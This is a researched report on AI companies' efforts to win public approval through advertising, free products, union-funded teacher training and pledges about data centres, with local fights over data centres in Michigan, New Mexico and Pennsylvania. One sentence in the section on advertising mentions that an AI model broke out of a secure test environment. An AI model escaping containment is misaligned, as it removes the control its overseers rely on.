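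Linke and Madson may thus have disclosed more than federal law clearly required by marking their posts as advertisements. But the label did little to show their followers who had paid. The word "ad" is usually enough in a video about running shoes, where viewers can see whose shoes they are, but viewers of a video about AI and China must guess whether the money came from a software company, a campaign or the government. Television rules are stricter and require broadcasters to tell viewers who paid for sponsored material, including material on political issues. Build American AI could have asked every creator to name it as the sponsor. Model Republic found one post on X that did so, which suggests that it was not difficult.

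### Why falling polls do not settle the matter

Wilkins discussed the July commercials alongside Pew's finding that far more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. Pew published it in March, four months before Meta's film appeared, so the finding cannot show how people responded to the film.

Better-timed polls would also fail to show whether the advertising worked. In Gallup's series, opinion of AI got worse between 2025 and 2026, while television spending was climbing. Opinion might have fallen further without the commercials, so the decline does not show that they failed or made things worse. If news about layoffs and data centres lowered approval of AI by eight points and the advertising raised it by three, the polls would show a fall of five points even though the campaign had worked. Meta's film about snowboarding appeared in the same week that an AI model broke out of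 a secure test environment, and the film could not be expected to cancel out that news.

Companies also advertise more when their reputation is getting worse. According to Angelo, they hired expensive communications staff in response to growing scepticism. Spending and hostility would then rise together even if every commercial improved public opinion somewhat.

ChatGPT gained users as OpenAI advertised more, but that doesn't show that the advertising caused the growth. ChatGPT had been gaining users quickly before, and people also took it up because their employer told them to or a friend recommended it. To separate the effect of a commercial from other influences, a company could broadcast it in some cities and not in similar ones, then compare opinion in both. Controlled tests of messages do something similar by showing a text or video to randomly chosen people and not to others.

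Whichever method a company used, it would have to decide what it wanted the commercial to change. "Dear Sydney" could have persuaded some parents to try Gemini and convinced others that Google did not understand children. A count of new users would have included only the first group.

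## Free products for students, teachers and whole countries

AI companies have also used free products and training as inducements. Since 2025 they have offered free subscriptions to students, free training to teachers and, in India, a free year of ChatGPT to anyone who signed up.

### Free subscriptions for students and countries

In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, free for college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May, a period that included final exams. Google soon offered American students its paid Gemini plan free until the summer of 2026 if they signed up by the end of June.

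Universities have also bought access in bulk. In February 2025 the 23-campus California State University system agreed to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It paid about $17 million for 18 months, or less than $2 a person per month. Students paid nothing directly, but the university could have spent the money on something else. The low price was OpenAI's inducement to the administrators who signed the contract.

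That same month, Estonia's government announced a similar agreement for secondary schools nationwide. About 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades were to get ChatGPT Edu first, from September 2025, and the programme included training for their teachers.

The offer in India was larger and simpler. From 4 November 2025, OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to everyone who signed up during a promotional period of unstated length. Existing Go subscribers got the free year automatically. The plan cost 399 rupees a month, about $5, and allowed more messages and file uploads than the free version, according to National Herald's *OpenAI's India strategy* (2025). The free year was therefore worth a little under $60.

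OpenAI said its offer of a free year of ChatGPT Go in India was to celebrate its first developer event in Bengaluru, according to TelecomTalk's *OpenAI to Offer Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Subscription in India* (2025). It also had a commercial motive. India was its second-largest market, but OpenAI had struggled to get people there to pay, and its competitors had free plans, according to Outlook Respawn's *OpenAI To Offer Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Plan in India* (2025). The AI search company Perplexity had made a deal with the phone company Airtel, and Google made one with Airtel's rival Jio in the same week that OpenAI announced its offer. The companies were competing for customers in India, where they faced little hostility.

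### What the companies get in return

The most obvious benefit to the companies is that people get into the habit of using their products. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years of college may later pay for it or ask an employer to. The first Indian subscribers' free year ended in November 2026, and the share who go on to pay will measure habit better than the number who signed up. Advertisements in ChatGPT may eventually earn OpenAI money from people who never subscribe.

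Some offers also give the company data. OpenAI may train its models on individual subscribers' conversations unless they turn this off, but it does not train on ChatGPT Edu users' conversations by default. The Indian offer could therefore provide training material in many languages, while OpenAI mostly gains future customers from the Californian contract.

Microsoft has the clearest path to later sales because schools already buy its software. It donates software and trains teachers to use Copilot through a $4 billion programme called Elevate. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) argued that Microsoft aims to tie a generation of teachers and students to its products. The site is hostile to both the company and the union leadership, but the claim is plausible because training people on a product is an ordinary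 way to sell it.

### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in Manhattan, with $23 million over five years from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site. OpenAI's share consists of $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help and computing, according to its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025).

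The academy offers free workshops and online courses, some of which count towards teachers' continuing education. The AFT expected it to reach 400,000 teachers, about a tenth of the American total, with 7.2 million students between them. The funding works out at about $58 a teacher, or just over $3 a student. OpenAI's contribution over the five years is less than a sixth of what it spent on national television advertising in 2025.

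The academy's early workshops introduced teachers to MagicSchool, Khanmigo and Microsoft's Copilot. The two unions involved, the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), do not endorse particular tools, according to the UFT's *AI academy launches*. A Microsoft product manager told the teachers that they can use prompt-writing skills on any platform. One teacher was pleased that Copilot already had information about the reading programme her school uses. Familiarity of this kind favours whichever company's product is being taught.

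The union had its own reasons to accept. Six in ten teachers were already using AI, according to a Gallup study cited by OpenAI, so the union's choice was mostly about who would train them. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, said that "technology is routinely weaponized against us" and that the academy would let teachers take control of it. Iolani Grullon, a Manhattan teacher, thought resisting AI would only make teachers' lives harder. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, has said that the union approached the companies.

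### A funded union that kept objecting

Less than a year later, in May 2026, Weingarten called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school students and on companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship, for anyone under 16. According to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026), she also wanted a tax on large technology companies and government-funded teacher training that did not depend on AI developers. Her union was then one year into a five-year programme that those developers were paying for.

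The money clearly did not silence Weingarten. It may have moderated her position, since she said she was "not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks", but she might have said the same without it. She credited the companies with keeping their promise not to influence the academy's curriculum. They had been slower to accept its privacy and safety standards because, unlike paying for workshops, that would have meant changing their products.

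Microsoft made that concession on 9 September 2026, when it signed a 30-page agreement with the academy. The agreement bars the company from training AI models on students' or teachers' data, selling the data or using it for advertising, and requires it to report breaches within 72 hours. It also bans companion chatbots for students. School districts can cancel their contracts and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the rules, according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed by then, though Weingarten said both were willing to make a similar agreement.

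The protection has gaps. Sparks (2026) explained in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that Microsoft may still use data about how students and teachers use its tools to "improve products" if it first removes identifying details, and that researchers have found AI models can often work out who is behind such data. The World Socialist Web Site says that the agreement expires after two years, protects only districts that ask, and excludes general-purpose products that schools use every day, including Microsoft 365 and Copilot. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the protections would apply automatically to every district from 1 November. Awkwardly, the organisation on the schools' side of the agreement gets more than half its money from Microsoft.

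### Boos at graduation

Many students were openly hostile to praise of AI. On 8 May 2026 Gloria Caulfield, an executive at a property company, told arts and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution". The crowd booed, and some shouted "AI SUCKS!", according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. They cheered when she then said that AI had not been a factor in their lives a few years earlier.

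The next day the record executive Scott Borchetta told graduates of Middle Tennessee State University that AI was rewriting music production. When they booed, he told them to "deal with it", Fortune (2026) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called graduates' fear rational, but they also reacted badly when he assured them that they could shape AI. At another college, an AI system read out the graduates' names and missed some of them. The president's explanation drew loud boos, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026).

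Arts graduates have more reason than most to dislike generative AI, and it is easy to join in when others boo a commencement speaker. Some of those who booed had probably used chatbots for their coursework. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* that the hostility had not stopped students from using AI to cheat in exams.

### Young people's use and opinions

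Surveys show the graduates' mood was common. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, with help from an education charity and an investment firm. Only 18% felt hopeful about AI, down from 27% a year earlier. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. But 51% used AI at least weekly, about the same as a year earlier, and curiosity was the most common feeling, at 49%.

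The share of them who agreed that AI helps people work faster fell from 66% to 56%. Eight in ten thought that relying on AI to finish tasks quickly would probably make learning harder later on. Among those with jobs, 48% thought AI's risks at work outweighed its benefits, and 15% thought the opposite.

Pew's figures, which McClain and Park published in August 2026, cover only adults. They show that young adults have changed much more than older adults in two years.

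| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 (%) | 2026 (%) | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39 | 55 | 61 | 73 |
| 30–49 | 47 | 51 | 66 | 74 |
| 50–64 | 56 | 47 | 69 | 72 |
| 65 and over | 59 | 59 | 58 | 63 |

For the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, though the share was still slightly lower than among people over 65. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose most among young adults. Fear about work probably explains part of their growing concern, but it cannot explain all of it, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more pessimistic about jobs while their overall concern fell.

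### Parents and the school bans

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to the eighth grade (about age 13). It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public school students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). High school students may use a limited set of approved tools. Hours later the Los Angeles school district announced its own one-year moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Software now blocks generative AI on the laptops and tablets the district gives them, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

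Both districts had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release and begun to relent in 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York proposed much looser rules in March 2026, leaving most decisions to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the city withdrew the proposal, and its schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". More than half of the City Council also signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms.

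Parents were the main force behind both moratoriums, but the companies had made their offers to other people. A mother who worries about what a chatbot might say to her seven-year-old gains nothing when the child's teacher attends a free workshop. One parent told the founder of a campaign group that today's children were "the guinea pig generation", according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Meanwhile, candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

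The academy did not persuade all teachers to defend AI in the classroom either. Some UFT members belonged to the coalition that had campaigned for a complete moratorium in New York, and Mulgrew supported the ban, although his union houses the academy. He called AI "a very dangerous thing" and wanted trained teachers to examine the products before the city let children use them, so he may see the training as a way to judge AI products rather than to spread them. New York's policy still lets teachers use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*.

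It is unclear how much student use will fall. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Education Week (2026) that schools may find it impossible to turn generative AI off completely because so many classroom tools now contain it. Children can also use generative AI on a phone at home.

### Did free access raise use or approval?

In Gallup's survey, 38% of young people who used AI daily felt hopeful about it, compared with 2% of those who never used it. An AI company could quote these figures, but they don't show that a free subscription makes people hopeful. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so the gap would exist even if using AI had never changed anyone's mind.

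Between 2025 and 2026, the share of school students who could reach AI tools from a school computer rose from 36% to 49%, and schools with AI rules became more likely to allow AI use. Young people's weekly use stayed the same, and their hopefulness about AI fell. Even among daily users, the hopeful share fell from 49% to 38%. The number of daily users barely changed, so less enthusiastic new users are unlikely to explain the fall. This is evidence against a large effect of access on use or approval, though bad news about jobs could have hidden a small one. Only 28% of students said their school provided AI tools.

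Comparing India with the United States is no better as a test of whether free products change opinion. In Pew's survey of other countries, which Faverio and Kikuchi summarised, only about one Indian in five was more concerned than excited about AI in spring 2025, and many had heard little about it. That was months before OpenAI offered Indians a free year, so the offer cannot have caused their attitude. OpenAI also made the offer to the whole country, which leaves no similar group of Indians without it to compare.

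Handing out free subscriptions by lottery would be a better test, and some existing programmes accidentally come close to this. Estonia gave ChatGPT to tenth- and eleventh-graders first, so researchers could compare them with twelfth-graders. In New York, the ban now covers eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, who are only a year older. Surveying both grades before and after the school year could show whether access at school changes how much children use AI and what they think of it. The surveys would measure only the effect of school access, since children in both grades can use ChatGPT at home.

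## Data centres: local opposition and the companies' pledges

People who live near planned data centres have taken their objections to local officials, who can refuse a permit. Parents in New York and Los Angeles also successfully pressed local officials to keep AI away from schoolchildren. People who worry about AI and jobs have no obvious place to vote on the issue, but they can go to a local township board meeting. Axios' *Big Tech faces Big Resistance* contrasted AI with social media, which grew without a huge building programme in places that could refuse it.

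### Why the buildings became the target

Electricity is the most common worry. Clark and Halsey (2026) write in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that a 100-megawatt data centre, modest by current standards, can use as much power as 90,000 homes. Utilities may have to build power stations and lines to serve it, and residents fear that their bills will cover the cost. The Star's *US mayors push back against data centre boom as AI backlash grows* reported that Arizona's largest utility says connecting every proposed data centre would raise demand to 19,000 megawatts, more than double its record peak.

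The computers also need cooling, often with water. On-site gas turbines and diesel generators produce noise and fumes. Elon Musk's company xAI ran at least 18 gas turbines in South Memphis, at times without permits, near mainly Black neighbourhoods that already had a lot of industrial pollution.

Many states give data centres tax breaks. Ruddock, who works for the campaign group Free Press, writes in *Trump and Big Tech’s PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little* (2026) that Georgia stood to lose $2.5 billion in a single year by exempting them from sales tax, and that Virginia lost $1.6 billion. Residents may think this a bad deal, since Microsoft itself says a data centre typically employs thousands of people during construction but only hundreds afterwards.

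Companies have also asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which stop them from naming the company or revealing how much power and water it wants. The mayor of Phoenix, Kate Gallego, said she often learns of a technology company's arrival only from the utility's list of its biggest customers. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, such as keeping land prices down, but residents who discover a project late tend to assume the worst.

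Officials who support a data centre can lose their jobs. In September 2026, voters in Independence, Missouri, recalled a councilman who had supported tax incentives for one, according to *Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district* (Schwentker, 2026). In Michigan, however, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Bridge Michigan, 2026) reported that residents had struggled to get recall votes onto the ballot and that town leaders felt unable to keep data centres out.

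### What the polls asked

In March 2026 Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In a similarly worded question, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

A few months earlier, researchers at Harvard and MIT had found more supporters than opponents. They asked about data centres alongside other industrial buildings in a poll reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*. Data centres were less popular than car factories and online retailers' warehouses but much more popular than petrochemical plants. Clark and Halsey, at Caltech, got a very different result a month later. Of these studies, only Annenberg Public Policy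 Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports results for the same question at two dates.

| Poll | Date | What people judged | Oppose % | Neither or unsure % | Support % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/MIT, in Axios | Nov 2025 | Data centre, compared with other industry | about 32 | about 28 | about 40 |
| Caltech, by Clark and Halsey | Dec 2025 | "Hyperscale" data centre, after figures on water and power | over 60 | over 25 | – |
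| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March 2026 | New data centres | 49 | about 30 | 21 |
| Gallup | March 2026 | Data centres for AI | 71 | about 2 | 27 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | New data centres | 61 | 25 | 14 |

The Harvard/MIT and Caltech polls both drew on YouGov's panel, so the gap of about 30 points probably comes more from the questions than from the respondents. The Caltech team told respondents that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity in one month. It then asked about a "hyperscale" data centre, the industry's word for the largest type. The Caltech poll included only registered voters, which may explain a little of the gap.

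Gallup and Annenberg interviewed people at about the same time in the spring, but their results differed by 22 points on opposition. Gallup mentioned AI in its question, while Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centres. Support differed by only six points, so most people who choose a middle option seem to become opponents when there isn't one. In YouGov's polls about AI in general, people expressed more goodwill when positive answers were easier to choose, but there seems to be less goodwill towards data centres.

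The rise in opposition to data centres from 49% to 61% in four months in Annenberg's surveys is better evidence of a real change, because the two figures are comparable. Opposition grew even though the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed about the same over those months (42% and then 39%).

Heavy AI users were also nearly as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre. In the summer survey, 60% of heavy users and 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month were opposed. The two groups differed much more on AI itself, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to harm the country. The Caltech poll had found frequent users noticeably more supportive of data centres, so the gap may have narrowed in the first half of 2026. If Annenberg is right, offering residents free chatbot subscriptions will do little to reduce opposition.

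Polls also differ on people's reasons. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy named equally often, and about one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic. The Harvard and MIT researchers measured which beliefs went with support or opposition, and found quality of life about twice as important as electricity prices, though two-thirds of their respondents expected local prices to rise. People might well mention electricity bills to pollsters because that sounds more reasonable than objecting to how a data centre looks.

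### Counting the stalled projects

The most quoted figures for what opponents have achieved come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects in the next quarter, worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking in that period. Data Center Watch had also found 843 opposition groups, in every state but Hawaii.

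These totals combine projects that councils rejected with projects delayed by a few months. The dollar figures count the full estimated value of each project, though a delayed project keeps most of its value. 10a Labs sells the project-by-project data, so outsiders cannot easily check how it decided that opposition caused a particular delay. A developer short of money or waiting for a grid connection may let people believe that protests caused the delay.

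Relae reports a smaller number because it counts only cancellations. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. This is the firmer measure of what opponents have stopped, though a developer who withdraws can apply again in another county.

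Axios reported that more than 1,500 data centres were under construction in the United States, about half as many as were already operating. In February, before most of the state action, Clark and Halsey argued that opposition was a minor concern for the biggest operators, which would rather expand existing sites than look for new ones. They saw connecting to the grid as the bigger constraint.

### States and towns call a halt

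Clark and Halsey described Texas as a fast-growing market with no cancellations. By August its governor, Greg Abbott, had frozen new projects until an audit was done. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already ordered a pause of up to a year on permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, then signed an order requiring projects to get local approval before state permits, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech is on a charm offensive*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Earlier in the year, Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban.

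The halts in New York and Texas will end unless officials extend them, so companies can wait them out. Shapiro's order is less restrictive in the short run but gives every council in Pennsylvania a lasting veto.

Towns have moved faster than states to pause data centre development. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026) counted at least 52 Michigan communities with a moratorium, usually for six months to a year. Some acted before any company had shown interest. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026) reports that Meridian Township, near Lansing, passed a six-month moratorium in May 2026 without having received any proposals, because its board wanted time to write rules first.

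Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, doubts that such bans reduce the national total. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) reports his view that developers shut out of one town will go somewhere else. He may be right, but a town votes on what is built locally.

### Are the harms overstated?

Park calls the opposition "a lack of education" and thinks the industry has explained itself badly. Journalist Brad Polumbo's Washington Examiner column *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026) makes this case most fully. It cites the analyst Andy Masley, who estimated that all American data centres will consume 8% as much water on site in 2030 as the country's golf industry consumes now. It also points to Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than any other county. A tax on their computer equipment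 is expected to bring in about $1.3 billion next year, 40% of the county's tax revenue, and has helped the county cut residents' property taxes by about 30% over a decade.

Polumbo cites research that data centres slightly lower electricity prices. This can happen because a grid has large fixed costs, such as wires and power stations, and a big new customer that pays its full share spreads them over more units of electricity. But household prices rise if the utility has to build expensive new plants for the customer and recovers part of the cost from households, or if the customer closes early and households have to cover the remaining costs. In Louisiana, Meta's data centre would require the utility Entergy to build more than $3 billion of new infrastructure, including three gas power stations.

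Critics accept that national averages look small but say that the harm depends on where people live. Microsoft admits that groundwater was already under pressure in Quincy, Washington, where it built a plant to recycle its cooling water instead of drawing on the local supply. Masley's estimate covers only water used on site, not water used to generate the electricity. Ruddock cites research that puts the health costs of air pollution from data centres' power supply at more than $5.5 billion nationwide over five years. Loudoun's bargain is also hard to copy in a state that has given up much of the tax.

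Fears about water use look exaggerated for many sites, especially those with newer cooling systems that recirculate the same liquid, but telling people so may not help. In the Caltech survey, a random third of respondents saw a comparison for the water (17 Olympic swimming pools, or seven golf courses for a month) and another third saw one for the electricity (100,000 homes, or an aluminium smelter). Neither changed the answers much. The comparisons were hardly reassuring, so this was not a fair test of the industry's best argument, but it gives no support to the idea that people object mainly because they lack context. Facts about water and power also don't address objections to the noise or the view.

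### What the companies promised

Microsoft went further than Park's advice. On 13 January 2026 it published *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), which concedes that companies as profitable as Microsoft should not ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity. It made five commitments:

- to pay enough for power that its data centres do not raise residents' prices
- to use less water and return more to each local water district than it takes out
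- to train local people for jobs
- to pay full local property taxes
- to fund AI training and local charities

Microsoft's promises about electricity and taxes are concessions because they change who bears the costs, while AI training at the public library is closer to a gift. Microsoft cannot keep the electricity promise alone, since state commissions approve the rates. It can only ask to pay more, and in Wisconsin it supports a separate rate under which very large customers cover the cost of serving them. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company would meet its goals.

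Microsoft also promised not to ask towns to cut their property taxes, but that promise doesn't cover the state sales tax exemptions that cost Georgia and Virginia so much. Microsoft cites Quincy as an example of what the taxes can do. The share of residents in poverty there fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and the county's property tax revenue tripled over two decades. The data centres surely helped, but poverty in a small farming town can fall for many other reasons over ten years.

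In March the White House organised a similar pledge for the whole industry, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to build or buy the power they need and pay for the grid upgrades. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) adds that they will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity. Paying regardless of use would protect households if demand for AI fell. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed first. By early August more than 300 companies had joined, according to The Next Web, and 23 governors had signed in July, according to MeriTalk.

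The pledge has no enforcement mechanism or penalties, as *Utilities join White House AI power pledge* noted. Ruddock objected that utility regulation happens mostly in the states, where the White House has little influence, and that the industry has fought binding versions there. The Data Center Coalition, a lobby group that includes every original signatory except xAI, reportedly opposed ending Virginia's tax exemption. A Georgia bill to make data centres pay for the power infrastructure they need failed the same week the pledge was signed, after the industry and the state's main utility opposed it. Indiana and Ohio, by contrast, have adopted special rates for very large users, which apply whether or not a company signed the pledge.

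Companies have also tried to win support through public events and advertising. OpenAI plans a data centre worth more than $30 billion near Savannah, Georgia, and about 1,000 people came to one open house in Effingham County. In Michigan, Altman told a crowd that a planned site could become "the site where cancer gets cured". Amodei thinks most people find promises of this sort deceptive. Meta spent millions on television commercials showing local people at work in its data centre in Altoona, Iowa.

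Those commercials probably appeal most to people who already approve of data centres. In Gallup's survey, 55% of supporters mentioned jobs, while opponents mentioned resources, pollution and their way of life. Open houses at least let neighbours ask about concerns such as noise.

### Lowell Township, Michigan

Lowell Township, outside Grand Rapids, tested Microsoft's approach from the beginning. In late 2025 a developer, Franklin Partners, asked the township to rezone a business park for a data centre but would describe its tenant only as an American-owned company. So many people wanted to attend the 8 December hearing that the township postponed it to January and moved it to a high school. The township then cancelled the hearing and, at the developer's request, paused the application.

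The township's supervisor, Jerry Hale, said officials had "not been able to get them to commit to anything", according to FOX 17's *'We don't have answers'*. But he had a reason to keep talking, because the neighbouring city, which supplies the township's water, needed to double the size of its water plant with or without a data centre. If the project went ahead, the developer could pay the estimated $10 million for the expansion; otherwise, local customers would have to. The data centre would use about 1% of the enlarged plant's capacity, by a preliminary estimate that Hale called "a little fuzzy".

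Microsoft then identified itself as the company behind the project. It dropped its non-disclosure agreements and its request for property tax breaks. On 5 March 2026 it presented its plans at a public meeting, with display boards on energy, water and jobs (Microsoft, *Lowell Charter Township public meeting recap*, 2026).

The next meetings were no calmer. On 18 May the township board voted 5–2 against a six-month moratorium that most speakers had supported, drawing boos and calls for a recall. The board did set up a committee to draft rules for data centres, with places for at least three private citizens, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center* (2026). Critics there included Marjorie Steele, founder of EDRA, a group that gives toolkits to opponents across the state.

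In June hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Lowell Township that lasted nearly six and a half hours and ended without a decision. FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting* reported that Microsoft had by then written "binding commitments" on property taxes, electricity costs and water-efficient design into its rezoning request. The township could presumably enforce these if it made them conditions of the rezoning, whereas nobody can enforce the White House pledge. A pipefitters' union manager said that Microsoft's openness had been very helpful. Nicole Ronda, a resident, still believed that the company had come for Michigan's water "despite what they say".

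Opponents continued to challenge the officials. On 16 June a county commission approved seven recall petitions against three of them (Meyer (2026), in *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances*). In November three residents filed to run against the board in 2027, citing the data centre and a lack of openness (Meyer (2026), in *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election*). Six days later the committee presented its draft ordinance, which had nearly 30 pages of requirements for developers (Meyer (2026), in *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*).

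Almost a year after the first hearing was due, the township was still writing its rules. Microsoft's concessions had not won it approval, though they may have helped defeat the moratorium, and opponents still complained about its early silence after it had become more open. Microsoft has even backed a moratorium in nearby Dorr Township, where it already owns land and is able to wait. Google did win approval elsewhere in Michigan. Officials in Van Buren Township approved its campus in October after months of opposition, according to Molina (2026), in *Van Buren Township officials approve plans for controversial Google data center campus*.

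### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Officials in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, approved Project Jupiter before the public knew that Oracle and OpenAI were behind it, according to The Next Web. The 2.45-gigawatt data centre is a central part of a $300 billion deal in which Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI. At full power, it would use as much electricity as about 2.2 million homes, by Clark and Halsey's measure.

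After the anger this caused, Oracle began a campaign for goodwill, posting leaflets to residents and giving money to local causes. It also argued that the site would use about as much drinking water as an office building and had already produced almost $80 million in state and local tax revenue. The comparison covers only drinking water, so it does not address worries about power or pollution. The tax revenue is a better argument, and residents can check it.

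By then, unlike Lowell's residents, the people of Doña Ana could no longer bargain. Officials had already approved the project, so residents could not make Oracle's promises a condition of approval. Their remaining way to object was to replace the officials, and one resident, Daisy Maldonado, ran for county commissioner partly on her opposition to the project.

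## Cash, bonuses and gifts for communities that host data centres

Oracle gave money to local causes in Doña Ana County after officials had approved its data centre. Other companies have offered much larger sums, sometimes before officials had decided whether to approve the project. Hoplamazian's *Want an animal shelter?* describes a $15 million animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, and a small forest that developers in Florida offered to plant around a project that later failed. Some of this money is a plain gift, some depends on a permit, and some reaches residents through taxes or a signed contract.

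### Cash for every household in Hazle Township

NorthPoint Development, a company from Kansas City, Missouri, wants to build 15 data centre buildings for Amazon in Hazle Township, in a former coal-mining area of north-eastern Pennsylvania. The site covers nearly 1,300 acres, including old strip mines. Governor Shapiro made the project a flagship of his programme to speed up state permits. The township's three supervisors still rejected it unanimously on 14 November 2025, in front of more than 200 residents, according to *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025) by Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centres.

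NorthPoint appealed to the county court and kept applying for state permits. At a state hearing in February 2026, residents asked about water, generator fumes and the old mine workings under the site. A NorthPoint vice-president agreed that roughly 70% of the treated wastewater used for cooling would evaporate, according to WVIA News' *Residents raise questions as developer describes Hazle Twp. data center plans* (2026).

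The company made its first large offer in May, a $30 million fund that would partly offset any rise in residents' utility bills (The Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package*). Later that month the judge ruled that the township's zoning hearing board had to consider the project. On 8 June the supervisors voted unanimously to suspend parts of their zoning rules for 180 days while they wrote new ones for data centres, as Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules* reported. Sixteen days after that vote, NorthPoint raised its offer to $165 million:

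- $45 million for grants of $10,000 to each of about 4,500 households, to spend as they like
- $15 million for community projects such as job training and youth programmes
- $105 million for the township, at $7 million a year for 15 years, which could pay for a police force and lower rubbish fees

The whole package comes to nearly $37,000 a household, though residents would get most of that as public services. According to the Times Leader, a local newspaper, residents would get the $10,000 grants only when the first building receives its occupancy certificate, the official permission to start using it. A resident who supports the project now might wait years for the money, and would get nothing if NorthPoint won approval but never finished a building. Leong (2026), in *AI Data Center Developer Promises $10K Checks To Residents*, described the cheques as conditional on the township changing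 its zoning. Both accounts can be true, since NorthPoint would need permission to build before it could open a building.

Members of a Facebook group opposed to the project quickly criticised the package, and one called it "bribery". Inside Climate News' *Echoes of the Past in Pennsylvania Coal Towns' Fight Against Data Centers* quoted a Scranton Times-Tribune editorial that called the fund "little more than a bribe". Leong reported that sceptics compared the $10,000 with what their homes might lose in value. A 5% fall in the value of a $200,000 house would equal the grant. Every eligible household would get the same amount, whether it was next to the site or miles away, so the people with the most to lose would benefit least.

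The area's history makes residents suspicious of companies that promise prosperity. Joanne Balay, a township resident, told Inside Climate News that coal mines had already scarred the area and that "we don't want any more damage done".

As part of its package, NorthPoint also promised to use no local drinking water for cooling, to keep noise at the boundary no louder than a dishwasher and to pay for any new transmission lines the project needs. But its plans put the nearest building a little over 1,500 feet from the closest house, and the county's model rules, which the supervisors were studying, recommend at least 2,000 feet. If the township adopted that distance and applied it to this project, NorthPoint would have to redraw its plans however much it paid.

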